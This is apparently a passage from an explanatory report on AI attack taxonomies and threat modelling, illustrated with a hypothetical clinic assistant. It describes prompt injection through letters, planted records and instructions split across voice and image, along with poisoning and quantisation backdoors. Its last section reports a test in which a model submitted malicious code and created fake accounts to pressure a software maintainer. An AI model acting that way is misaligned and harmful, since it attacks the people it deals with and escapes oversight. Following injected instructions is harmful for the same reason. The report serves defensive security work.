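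However, the list doesn't classify risks by entry point. Memory poisoning is defined by what an attacker corrupts, while cascading failure is a pattern of damage that can begin with an honest mistake. A single planted document might involve half the entries. The list's basis is also less clear than press reports suggest. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says it was built from real incidents, while OWASP's announcement emphasises its contributors' judgement. Invicti reports that the LLM list's editors recommend using both lists, since neither covers everything. NIST's November 2026 draft likewise gives agents their own index.

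### Modality or role?

The argument for sorting by role is based on how agents fail. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps a company's security staff rank alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will look up, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. If the assistant follows these instructions instead of treating them as evidence, it may mark a serious attack as unimportant, so no human ever examines it.

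Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its own legitimate authority. The mistake is the same whatever the modality of the planted material. A defender has to decide which sources may give orders and which actions need approval, and the same decisions apply to a web page, a photographed letter and a voice message. If the clinic had separate rules for each modality, an attacker would use the one with the weakest rules.

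Supporters of modality categories can point out that some attacks depend on the physics of a sensor. Ultrasound exploits microphones and flickering lamps exploit cameras' rolling shutters, and no rule about authority would help an engineer fix either. Some effects also exist in only one modality. A panicked tone of voice, for example, made an audio model comply with requests that it refused when they were spoken neutrally.

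The consultant Christian Schneider argues in *Multimodal prompt injection* that models have weaker safeguards for images and sound because developers designed safety training mainly for text. This is plausible as a general tendency, but he goes too far in saying that models were never trained to resist instructions in these forms. In the audio tests described earlier, few plain spoken requests for harmful content succeeded, so the safeguards partly carried over to speech.

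The two approaches answer different questions. To tell which one an attack raises, it helps to imagine replacing the input with an accurate written description of what an attentive person would see or hear, and to ask whether the attack would still work. The description would include the printed line in the letter, so that attack would still work, and the problem is one of authority. The description would omit the ultrasonic command and the line that appears only after resizing. Those attacks depend on a difference between human and machine perception, which a defender can understand only by studying the modality.

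Many attacks depend on both the type of input and what the system can do. The tampered recordings that hijacked voice agents were concealed using the physics of sound, but they were dangerous because the agents could send emails. Li and colleagues account for both by sorting attacks at two levels. They sort first by what the system can do: perception, cognition, planning, action, tools and memory. Within perception, they then sort by sense (vision, hearing, spatial perception, motion, and combinations of these).

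Their order seems right for joined systems, but it keeps modality only at the innermost layer, and a tone of voice can affect a model's decisions as well as its processing of speech. Labeling every attack separately by modality, wherever it takes effect, would be safer. A clinic that adds a camera to a voice assistant doesn't need a new rule about who may order the release of a patient's records, but it does need new tests for whether someone could use a picture to get around the rule.

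## How do practitioners use the taxonomies?

Security teams reviewing a planned system typically ask what they are building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether they have done it well enough. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, uses ATLAS to identify what could go wrong but warns that a taxonomy alone is not enough. A team also needs a description of its own system, a way to get from a threat to a defence, and a test of the result.

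### Threat modelling before release

The OWASP AI Exchange is an open guide with more than 170 authors. Using its *AI Security Overview*, readers answer questions about their system, get a list of the threats that apply, and look up the controls (defensive measures) for each one. Unlike OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, the guide covers all kinds of AI.

The Exchange warns that reviews become difficult when a team treats "the AI" as one component. A team may rent a hosted model, run a model that someone else trained, or train or adapt its own, and each option gives it more to protect than the one before. Suppose the clinic rents its language model, downloads its speech recogniser and fine-tunes its document reader. Poisoning threatens all three, but the clinic can inspect only the training data it used for fine-tuning. It can check where the recogniser's file came from, and it has to ask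 the language model's supplier for evidence. The Exchange therefore recommends recording separately who is responsible for each component.

Prateek Kalasannavar, a security engineer at the computer maker Lenovo, describes the Exchange as an anchor for mapping attack surfaces and writing AI-specific tests. His comment is an endorsement on the Exchange's own site, so it is evidence that Lenovo uses the guide, but not that the guide has made Lenovo's products safer.

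### Treating the model as a threat actor

Threat models usually list the AI model among the things to protect. The security company NCC Group also lists it among the possible attackers, in a method called Models-As-Threat-Actors. The model doesn't need bad intentions to be treated this way, as nccdavid (2024) explains in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*. Anyone who can get text into a language model's input may be able to steer it, so designers should assume it will sometimes act on an attacker's behalf.

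The method starts from a simple architecture. A server holds protected data, and users reach it through an interface that checks what they may see. The language model also has access to the server, often with fewer restrictions. The analyst then works through four scenarios:

- The attacker uses the model to read or change data that the user interface would block.
- The attacker changes what the model tells other users, for example by planting text that it will read later.
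- The attacker poisons the training data.
- The attacker goes after something the model holds or can use, such as secrets in its instructions, its connections to other software, or its computing power.

From these, nccdavid derives a design rule: a model should not have access to anything that the designer would deny to an attacker. The rule can be written as

access(model) ⊆ access(s), for every source s that the model reads

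This is very strict for the clinic. The assistant reads letters from people the clinic can't identify. Those people should have no access to patient records, so a model that reads their letters should have none either.

To keep such a system useful, nccdavid suggests splitting the work between two models. One takes requests from trusted users and can use tools. The other reads material from outsiders and has no access to tools or private data. When a user wants a summary of outside material, the first model writes a placeholder, and ordinary software replaces it with the second model's summary just before the user sees the answer. The model with the tools never reads the outsider's text, so instructions hidden in that text can't reach it.

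The split prevents some useful automation. If a referral letter contains a request for a blood test, the model that can book the test never receives that request, so a nurse has to read the summary and request the test. nccdavid acknowledges that the design doesn't solve the problem for every application. He also supports the method with known attacks rather than with measurements of how many it prevents.

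The idea applies to other kinds of model too. In another of nccdavid's examples, a model stops a factory's machines when it detects danger to life. A designer who distrusts the model can keep it and add simple checks that stop the machines in conditions known to be dangerous, whatever the model outputs.

### Planning red-team tests

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The team can use a taxonomy as a checklist, but it also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' workflow, testers first list what the system is supposed to achieve and find the model's decisions that affect those objectives. They then work out how an outsider could influence those decisions, define failure, run test scenarios and report the evidence.

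At the clinic, one objective would be that a patient's details reach only that patient and the staff treating them. The assistant fails a test if it sends those details to anyone else. Practitioners then use the taxonomies to choose routes to try, such as a spoken request, a printed instruction or a planted record. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a model's error as a successful attack only if the attacker has a feasible route under a stated threat model and the resulting behaviour violates an objective. A misspelled street name in a transcript would not count unless somebody could use the error to misdirect a letter.

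*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an open-source testing framework that needs a separate test procedure for each type of system or component. Its procedure for language models uses 25 multi-turn conversations, selected from 560 in earlier research, in which the user conceals a harmful purpose. All nine recent models tested were vulnerable to some degree. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked and was right 92% of the time, which would mean about two wrong verdicts in 25.

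Some components have fewer testing tools than others. Of the tools that Lempinen and colleagues compare, garak and PyRIT focus on language models and other generative AI. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also handles images, audio and video, but it is difficult to set up and offers little support for natural language. They also cite a review that found many ways to test image-based generative AI but very few for text, audio or video. A clinic could therefore identify a threat to its speech recogniser but have no convenient way to test for it.

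Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out that this rate may not be reproducible between sessions and that it depends on the choice of prompts. For a bank's chatbot, they propose separate rates for prompts about banking and prompts about other subjects. Separate rates would also help the clinic, where a test of general requests for forbidden information might never involve the patient records.

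### Labelling incidents

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that organisations collect and share. Sharing it depends on common labels, because a bank can't search another bank's reports for an attack if the two use different names for it. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider ATLAS well suited to this work because companies can integrate it directly into their existing intelligence feeds. They consider guidance from Google and the EU's cybersecurity agency more useful for prevention.

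*OllamaDrama* (2026) used ATLAS to describe attacks on language models and the infrastructure around them. The study deployed a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, to measure what happens to language-model servers exposed to the internet. It sensibly excluded attacks on training, since a decoy server can record only what people do to a running system.

People who record incidents often leave out the taxonomy labels. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents by March 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all records had basic details such as the date and the organisation involved, but most reports had no taxonomy labels, which were optional. Counts of incidents by category in such a database may therefore reflect who took the time to label them more than which attacks are common.

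The AI Vulnerability Database labels each entry in two ways, so auditors can sort by effect (security, ethics or performance) and developers by stage of development. This is a practical answer to the disagreement over what to sort by, but the database is small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. One report describes a model whose judgment of a neutral sentence about where a film was made changed with the country named. The model was biased, but nobody had attacked it, so the database can't be used to count attacks.

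OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* labels incidents in more detail. Its project description lists 50 incidents, some real and some from research. For each one, the crosswalk records where the attack started, how it spread, where it did harm and where detection failed. These details describe attacks on joined systems better than a single category does. For the clinic's malicious letter, the record would list the camera's input as the origin and the messaging tool as the place of harm. Analysts can export the records in a standard format that security monitoring software reads.

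### Choosing controls

A list of attacks doesn't specify which defences a company needs. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS prescribes no controls or management practices, so organisations have to combine it with something else. The gap is real, though Cisco had a reason to stress it because it was presenting its own framework.

In July 2025, OWASP and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, announced a joint set of controls based partly on the AI Exchange. According to GlobeNewswire's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025), the set would cover six areas: access, data, deployment, inference, monitoring and governance. These are areas of defensive work and don't match attacks one-to-one. The clinic, for instance, would need three kinds of control against prompt injection: limits on what the model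 can open (access), checks on its inputs and outputs (inference) and a record of what it sent (monitoring).

A company may want to insure against the risks that remain after it has installed every control it can afford. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares the threats in ATLAS and the OWASP lists with named insurance products. It sorts the threats into those a policy expressly covers, those it excludes, and those it does not address. The last group is awkward for the buyer, because the buyer and the insurer may discover only after an attack that they read the policy differently.

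### Writing standards and procurement rules

Standards turn the names of attacks into requirements. The OWASP AI Exchange has taken part in two standards projects: ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, and prEN 18282, a European standard intended to support the EU's AI Act. The Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to each. According to its *AI Exchange Charter*, it aims to drive standards without setting one itself.

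Both projects have moved slowly. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange and works on both standards, reported in a message to OWASP's board (*OWASP's role in standardization*, 2025) that the European working group had approved the contribution and that consultation had begun on 7 February 2025. The European draft, *prEN 18282*, entered its formal enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, according to the record from CEN, the European standards body. The international draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, was open for public comment until 9 July 2025, according to a listing from DIN, the German standards body (2025). The OWASP AI Exchange says on its current home page that it shaped both documents. The page counts support a claim of substantial involvement, but they don't show how much of the text survived the later rounds of comment.

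The European draft applies to high-risk AI systems. Its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* listing, mentions data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. These categories come almost word for word from Article 15 of the AI Act, so a small taxonomy of attacks is already part of EU law. That taxonomy has no separate category for prompt injection. A lawyer could count an injected instruction as an input designed to cause a mistake, although following the instruction doesn't involve misreading the input.

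Taxonomies can also inform procurement rules. OWASP's crosswalk matches each risk on its lists to controls used by FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves the security of cloud services for its agencies. An agency buying a chatbot can therefore express its concern about prompt injection as requirements that its suppliers already know.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries on one list to those on another. OWASP's largest crosswalk for AI is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026. According to the project's page, it connects 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO documents, ATLAS and the AI Act. That makes 1,275 possible pairs of vulnerability and framework, and many pairs involve several controls.

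Different staff can use the same table for different jobs. A compliance officer selects the frameworks the company already follows and gets a list of risks those frameworks don't cover. A security engineer looks up a risk and finds the relevant controls. A red team finds ready-made tests labelled with OWASP's entries. An earlier version of the table also offered a score of a company's coverage "in 60 seconds". Such a score may help find an obvious gap, but choosing a framework from a menu doesn't show that anyone has put its controls in place or that they work.

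Some of the need for crosswalks is unavoidable because the frameworks have different purposes. ISO 27001 concerns how a company manages information security, PCI DSS protects card payments, and the AI Act sets legal duties. A taxonomy of attacks couldn't replace any of them. A hospital that takes card payments and uses an AI assistant may have to satisfy all three, and having three teams investigate the same risk separately would be wasteful.

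Practitioners also need crosswalks because the taxonomies themselves overlap. The earlier version of OWASP's crosswalk covered 41 entries from its lists for language models, agents and data security, and included a table matching the three lists to one another, even though they came from the same organisation. Other groups maintain further crosswalks. The website for the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and GenAI* offers one that connects the agent list with AIUC-1, a certification scheme. The AI Exchange is working on its own mapping to NIST, ATLAS and the European standards body ETSI. Its contributors describe the standards as fragmented and inconsistent, and security teams that want help relating them to one another now also have to choose among crosswalks.

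Matched entries are seldom equivalent. A control matched to an attack may prevent it, limit its damage or only help to investigate it afterwards. Some entries have no match. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no counterpart in ATLAS for five of their attacks: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer. A team that relies on ATLAS can use these gaps to see where it needs additional guidance.

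Crosswalks also go out of date when one of the lists changes. OWASP numbers its Top 10 by rank, and the earlier crosswalk used the 2025 numbers, in which LLM04 meant data and model poisoning. In the August 2026 edition, supply chain risks rank fourth. A company that updated the list but not its test labels could believe it had tested for supply chain risks when it had tested for poisoning. Every label therefore needs to include the edition year.

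### What practitioners know

These tools help only people who already recognise the threats. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for a study published in 2020. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the study's main finding was that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning attacks.

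An interview study by Grosse, Backes and colleagues (2021), *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. However, they considered the security of whole workflows with several components, which is closer to an attack-surface map than the focus on single models in most academic research.

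In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of machine-learning security. When asked about their most pressing security challenges, participants mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. Those who knew more about such attacks were more worried about them.

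Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that someone had got around one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. In one poisoning case, staff who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Several people who dismissed evasion as irrelevant gave reasons that applied to training data, so they had probably confused it with poisoning. A shared vocabulary would help only if people learned the definitions as well as the names.

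Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for a 2023 study. Kakkad and colleagues report that a key obstacle was practitioners' limited contact with attacks on AI systems and with tools for studying them.

The largest of these surveys, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), covered how much access outsiders have to AI systems. It received answers from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Most either let outsiders submit inputs and see the model's outputs (32.8%) or gave them no access (25.1%). Only 4.1% had systems open to white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

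The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. Eight of the eleven black-box evasion methods that the researchers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. The survey's figures add up to about 24% of participants allowing at least 1,000, which is enough for any of these eight methods. Another 15.6% allowed outsiders fewer than 100. The clinic's camera would probably belong in this group, since a receptionist would notice someone holding up hundreds of cards.

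Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic. For example, 13 of 16 papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of survey participants made their training data publicly accessible. This criticism is weaker for language models now, since the simple backdoor described earlier needed only a tiny share of the pretraining data. Many companies also leave an indirect route open, as 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from outside suppliers. The survey excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so its results don't apply well to the many teams that now build on hosted language models.

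Kakkad and colleagues published the most recent of these studies in February 2026, but they recruited participants at a 2023 conference and through a university alumni site. Only 12 professionals took part. Concern about attacks on machine learning was related to a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035) but not to a background in machine learning. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The researchers ran six tests, and a common correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Neither security result meets that threshold, although one of the results for a background in privacy does (p = 0.001). The finding fits the survey of 139 people but is weak evidence on its own.

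All these studies mainly cover attacks, access and training. They contain little evidence on how many teams use ATLAS, NIST's index or an OWASP list, or whether those teams build safer systems.

### Mapping the clinic assistant

The clinic can now make its own map. The analyst starts by listing the places where something can enter the assistant, then names the component and stage that receive it and asks who controls the input. Next, the analyst looks up each threat in two taxonomies. The likelihood of an attack (L) and its impact (I) each get a score from 1 to 5, and the risk is their product:

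R = L × I

The scores below are invented for illustration. A real clinic would base them on its own system, its staff's experience and the results of tests.

| Rank | Entry point and threat | Component and stage | Who controls the input | NIST category | ATLAS technique | L | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera: a printed line in a letter gives orders | Language model, reading the document text | Whoever wrote or handled the letter | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | LLM prompt injection, indirect | 3 | 5 | 15 |
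| 2 | Microphone: a patient talks the assistant into breaking its rules | Language model, reading the transcript | The patient | Direct prompt injection (.018) | LLM prompt injection, direct | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | Patient files: a planted note gives orders | Records search, retrieval | Staff, and outsiders whose documents staff file | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | LLM prompt injection, indirect | 2 | 5 | 10 |
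| 4 | Microphone: a sound changes a drug's name in the transcript | Speech recogniser, feature extraction and inference | Anyone close enough to be heard | Evasion (.022) | Evade ML Model | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | Camera: a pattern on a card makes the software misread it | Document reader, inference | The patient, or whoever supplied the card | Evasion (.022) | Evade ML Model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 6= | Model file: a downloaded recogniser contains a backdoor | Speech recogniser, before installation | The supplier or download site | Model poisoning (.051) | Supply chain compromise: model | 1 | 5 | 5 |
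| 6= | Standing instructions: an intruder rewrites them | Language model, system prompt | Anyone with the administrator's password | None; ordinary cybersecurity | Valid accounts | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | Microphone or camera: very long inputs slow the service | All models, inference | Anyone at the desk | Energy-latency attack | Denial of ML service | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Using two taxonomies helps with the row about standing instructions, because ATLAS includes a stolen password as a step in an attack, while NIST's index has no entry for it. Both taxonomies put the malicious letter and the planted note in the same category, but the column showing who controls the input separates them. The clinic can address the note by restricting who may add to a patient's file, but it can't restrict who writes letters.

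The ranking is imprecise because a one-point change in a score can alter it. If the analyst lowered the likelihood for the letter from 3 to 2, the letter's risk would fall from 15 to 10 and it would share second place with the planted note. Multiplication also gives a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1), though a clinic may reasonably want to deal with the disaster first. The scores are most useful for starting a discussion about which threats to test, and the analyst should write down the reason for each score so that others can challenge it.

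The table also has a serious gap, because it omits attacks in which every component works correctly. Suppose a stranger finds Mrs Jones's referral letter on a bus. He walks up to the desk, says that he is collecting her test results, holds the letter up to the camera and gives his own phone number. The speech recogniser transcribes his words correctly, the document reader correctly reads a genuine letter, the records search finds the right patient, and the messaging tool sends Mrs Jones's results to the number he gave.

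An analyst who examines one component at a time will miss this attack, because no input is malicious and no model makes an error. The attack works because no component is responsible for checking that the speaker, the letter and the phone number belong to the same person. NIST's attack categories don't fit the case well, although an analyst using STRIDE would call it spoofing. The attack needs no technical skill, so a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5 would be reasonable, giving a risk of 20, higher than anything in the table.

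Two of the methods described above would probably have caught this problem. A tester who started from the objective that only the right people receive patients' details would look for every way to violate it, including simply asking for the details. An analyst following NCC Group's rule would object that the model can open records the person at the desk has no proven right to see. The clinic could require proof of identity before the records search returns anything, and send results only to the phone number already on file.

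## What do the taxonomies leave out?

The clinic's analyst examined one component at a time and so missed the stranger with Mrs Jones's letter. A more careful analyst could still miss an attack that the taxonomy doesn't list. Authors leave out some kinds of attack deliberately and expect readers to look them up elsewhere. Other gaps are oversights, or concern attacks that nobody had tried when the authors wrote. The easiest way to find these gaps is to compare taxonomies.

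### Comparing the lists

Kiribuchi and colleagues found that two of the attacks they list are missing from NIST's index and five from ATLAS. Adversarial fine-tuning is missing from both, so six attacks are missing from at least one. The last column below shows whether each of the six appears among the identifiers in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*.

| Attack | NIST, 2025 edition | ATLAS, as compared in 2025 | Cisco, December 2025 |
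|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | In the text, without a number | Unsafe ML artifacts; injected payload | Code execution |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | In the text, without a number | None | None |
| Attribute inference | Reconstruction (.032) | None | None |
| Property inference | Property inference (.034) | None | None |
| Prompt stealing | Data extraction (.038) | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Model extraction (.031) | None | None |

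In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person in the training data, such as age and gender, and uses the model to work out a sensitive one, such as a genetic trait. None of the five attacks missing from ATLAS has its own entry in Cisco's framework either, although that framework has 112 subtechniques and Cisco calls it the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date. A broader entry might cover some of them. For example, an analyst could file Rowhammer under Cisco's "weight reconstruction".

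Two taxonomies can include the same attack but differ on what it can do. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe Rowhammer as a way both to copy a model and to make it malfunction, but Vassilev and colleagues mention it only as a way to copy one. But the Japanese guide's diagram of a typical AI system has no place for federated learning, as Kiribuchi and colleagues acknowledge, and most model poisoning attacks in the NIST report target it. NIST's report would therefore be more useful to hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their patients' records.

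The NIST column is still current, since the March 2025 edition is the latest finished one. ATLAS has changed much more. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a continuing project with 16 companies contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in a phase that ended with the April 2026 updates. It emphasizes agents and language models but doesn't name the new entries, so some of the five gaps may have closed. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a team should search the current version before relying on a "None" in the table.

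### Missing threats or missing details?

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in ATLAS on a larger scale. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also examined 854 software repositories and used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract attackers' methods from more than 300 articles.

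The study, published in December 2025, lists several threats that are not in ATLAS, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, leaks of memorised training data, and "preference-guided" attacks. In a preference-guided attack, the attacker asks a model to compare possible inputs and uses its choices to improve the next attempt.

The Japanese comparison makes the first two claims doubtful. It lists ATLAS entries for model extraction and for data leakage from language models, so ATLAS already had those categories and presumably lacked only the particular cases or methods. Preference-guided attacks are a stronger candidate for a missing category, although they too are a new way to produce jailbreaks and adversarial examples, which ATLAS already covered.

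The level of detail in a taxonomy matters to defenders. Hiding a model's confidence scores makes some attacks harder, but it does nothing against an attacker who needs only the model's written answers. An entry called "jailbreak" would not distinguish between these two kinds of attack.

The most frequent flaws in the repositories were denial of service, poor checking of inputs, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The components behind the most severe flaws included the core of the Linux operating system and Pillow, a library that opens image files. If the clinic's document reader uses Pillow, a malicious picture could exploit such a flaw before any model receives it. The clinic needs to know about this, but it is an ordinary software flaw with ordinary remedies, so a list of attacks on AI can reasonably omit it.

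The study's classifications also need checking by hand. Foundjem and colleagues give GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images, but GPT-2 is a language model that uses a transformer, a quite different design.

### Limits that the authors chose

Vassilev and colleagues explicitly limit the NIST report to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude flaws that cause trouble without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and do not cover how an organisation should decide which risks to accept.

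This boundary explains one of the two gaps that Kiribuchi and colleagues found. Malicious code in a model file runs regardless of what the model has learned, so code injection mostly falls outside NIST's subject. The other gap, adversarial fine-tuning, falls within it, and NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI lists "fine-tuning circumvention" under misuse. The index leaves it out, which looks like an oversight.

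Kiribuchi and colleagues set similar limits. They assume that ordinary protections against intruders are in place, and they leave out model theft by someone who breaks into the server. They don't claim to cover all the research.

Such limits make sense because security teams already have detailed catalogues of stolen passwords and unpatched servers, and copying them into an AI taxonomy would create a second version to keep up to date. But the division can look odd to a victim. A company whose model someone copies through thousands of queries can find the attack listed under model extraction. If a burglar copies the same model from a disk, the company loses just as much but has to look in a different taxonomy.

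The arrangement also depends on the other taxonomy covering what the first leaves out. Such coverage is becoming more likely. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) report that the October release of ATT&CK, the conventional catalogue on which MITRE modelled ATLAS, added techniques that focus on or use AI.

### Voices, sensors and tables

Taxonomies of speech attacks cover systems that take speech as input far more than systems that produce it. A speech synthesiser can be a target, for example if someone tampers with its training recordings so that it mispronounces the name of a drug. It can also be an attacker's tool, as when a fraudster uses it to clone a person's voice from a recording and plays the result to a bank's voice check.

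The general schemes can treat tampering with a synthesiser as poisoning, but voice cloning fits them less well. NIST defines evasion as modifying an input, whereas a cloned voice is a new recording. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless classify comparable fraud as evasion, such as the attempts to fool ID.me, whose face recognition several US state agencies used to verify identities. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020, in which people used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

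NIST's misuse category, which covers getting around an owner's restrictions, applies to voice cloning only if the cloning software has restrictions to get around. Cisco's list covers scams and impersonation but has no entry named for voice cloning. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to telephone a nurse, the call doesn't attack an AI system, so a taxonomy of attacks on AI can reasonably omit it. The nurse's clinic still needs a procedure for such calls.

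Video gets slightly more attention. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a few frames from attacks that change all of them. This distinction would help a defender decide whether to compare neighbouring frames. Kiribuchi and colleagues' table of published experiments has no entry for video or LiDAR.

NIST counts LiDAR as a kind of image, which hides an important difference in how it can be attacked. An attacker can send false laser pulses to the sensor to make it detect an object that isn't there. A bystander might notice a projected picture, but wouldn't notice these pulses because they are usually infrared. ATLAS does include some attacks on sensors. A 2025 copy of its entries, kept by the open-source threat-sharing project MISP, has one for physical countermeasures, which covers stickers, disguises and interference with sensors. That entry is broad enough to include LiDAR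 attacks, but it gives defenders little help in deciding whether to improve the sensor or the model.

Some taxonomies, but not all, have gaps in their coverage of tabular data, the rows and columns behind many medical and financial decisions. NIST cites poisoning of models for healthcare and business, privacy attacks on healthcare data, and evasion of financial models, while the Japanese table includes tabular data for several attacks but not for evasion. Someone trying to evade a loan model faces constraints that don't apply to altering a photograph. For instance, an applicant can overstate their income, but the lender may already know their age.

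NIST's list of common modalities omits recommender systems, which choose products or videos based on people's past behaviour. An attacker can open hundreds of fake accounts and use them to promote a product. This counts as data poisoning, but the category is of limited use here because NIST treats control over training data as a special capability, while every customer of a recommender system has a little of it by design.

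### Hardware, compression and people

Hardware appears in these lists mostly as a way to steal a model. Besides Rowhammer, Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who recovered simple neural networks from a device's electromagnetic signals. NIST's index has no entry for corrupting a model through its memory chips, and ATLAS had none for Rowhammer when Kiribuchi and colleagues compared them. Someone who rents a whole system from a large cloud company can probably leave hardware security to the supplier, but a clinic that runs its system on a computer under the front desk is responsible for its own.

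A less obvious gap concerns compression. Engineers often use quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, to run the model on a cheaper device. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers shrinks a 4-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 2. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after a widely used form of quantisation. If the clinic tested the full model and then installed a compressed one, it would not have tested the model it was using. The report discusses this attack, but the index has no entry for quantisation.

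People appear in the taxonomies mainly as victims. NIST has an entry (.036) for attacks in which a hijacked chatbot persuades its user to reveal personal information. No entry covers the employee who approves an agent's actions without reading them, although OWASP's agent list comes close with its category for misplaced trust. Cisco acknowledges that human operators can introduce vulnerabilities, but none of its 19 objectives is about operators.

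This omission can make a risk estimate wrong. In the earlier example of the malicious letter, the newer model had a 19% chance of leaking records, which fell to 1.9% if a nurse caught nine out of ten bad messages. If months of harmless messages made the nurse less careful, so that she caught only half, the risk would rise to 9.5% even though the AI had not changed.

### Cisco's criticism of ATLAS

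Cisco argues that ATLAS has gaps in its coverage of multimodal attacks and agent coordination, and that it relies on documented attacks rather than anticipated ones. Cisco rates its own framework and existing ones on seven criteria. ATLAS gets "No" for both multimodal coverage and "multi-agent/tools", NIST's taxonomy gets "Partial" for both, and Cisco's framework gets "Yes" for all seven. Cisco chose the criteria and assigned the ratings, so the comparison is likely to favor its own framework.

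Some of the criticism was already out of date when Cisco published it in December 2025. The September update to ATLAS had added techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity. It also introduced maturity levels for techniques, including "feasible" for attacks that have worked only in research. ATLAS can therefore include a method before criminals use it, as long as someone has shown that it works. Cisco's point about coordination between several agents may have been stronger, since techniques for a single agent don't necessarily cover that coordination.

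The multimodal criticism has more substance. A catalogue can include attacks on pictures and attacks on sound but have no category for an attack that needs both. Cisco has such a category, which includes a technique where the attacker splits malicious content between inputs. Someone at the clinic might say half of an instruction aloud and print the other half on a card. A filter that checked the transcript and the card separately could pass both.

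Vassilev and colleagues also warn that attackers can target several modalities at once, or mislead a multimodal model by changing just one of its inputs, but their index has no entry for either case. Cisco's additions are also uneven, with a single subtechnique for false sensor signals that would have to cover both an ultrasonic command and a flickering lamp.

### When the attacker is not outside

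Nearly all these taxonomies assume that the attacker is someone other than the AI, such as a stranger, a customer or even an employee, and that the AI is the target or the tool. NCC Group's advice to treat a model as a possible attacker rests on the same assumption, because in its scenario the model misbehaves on behalf of whoever controls its input.

Taxonomies that list only attacks on AI systems leave out attacks carried out by them. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test is poor evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary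 product.

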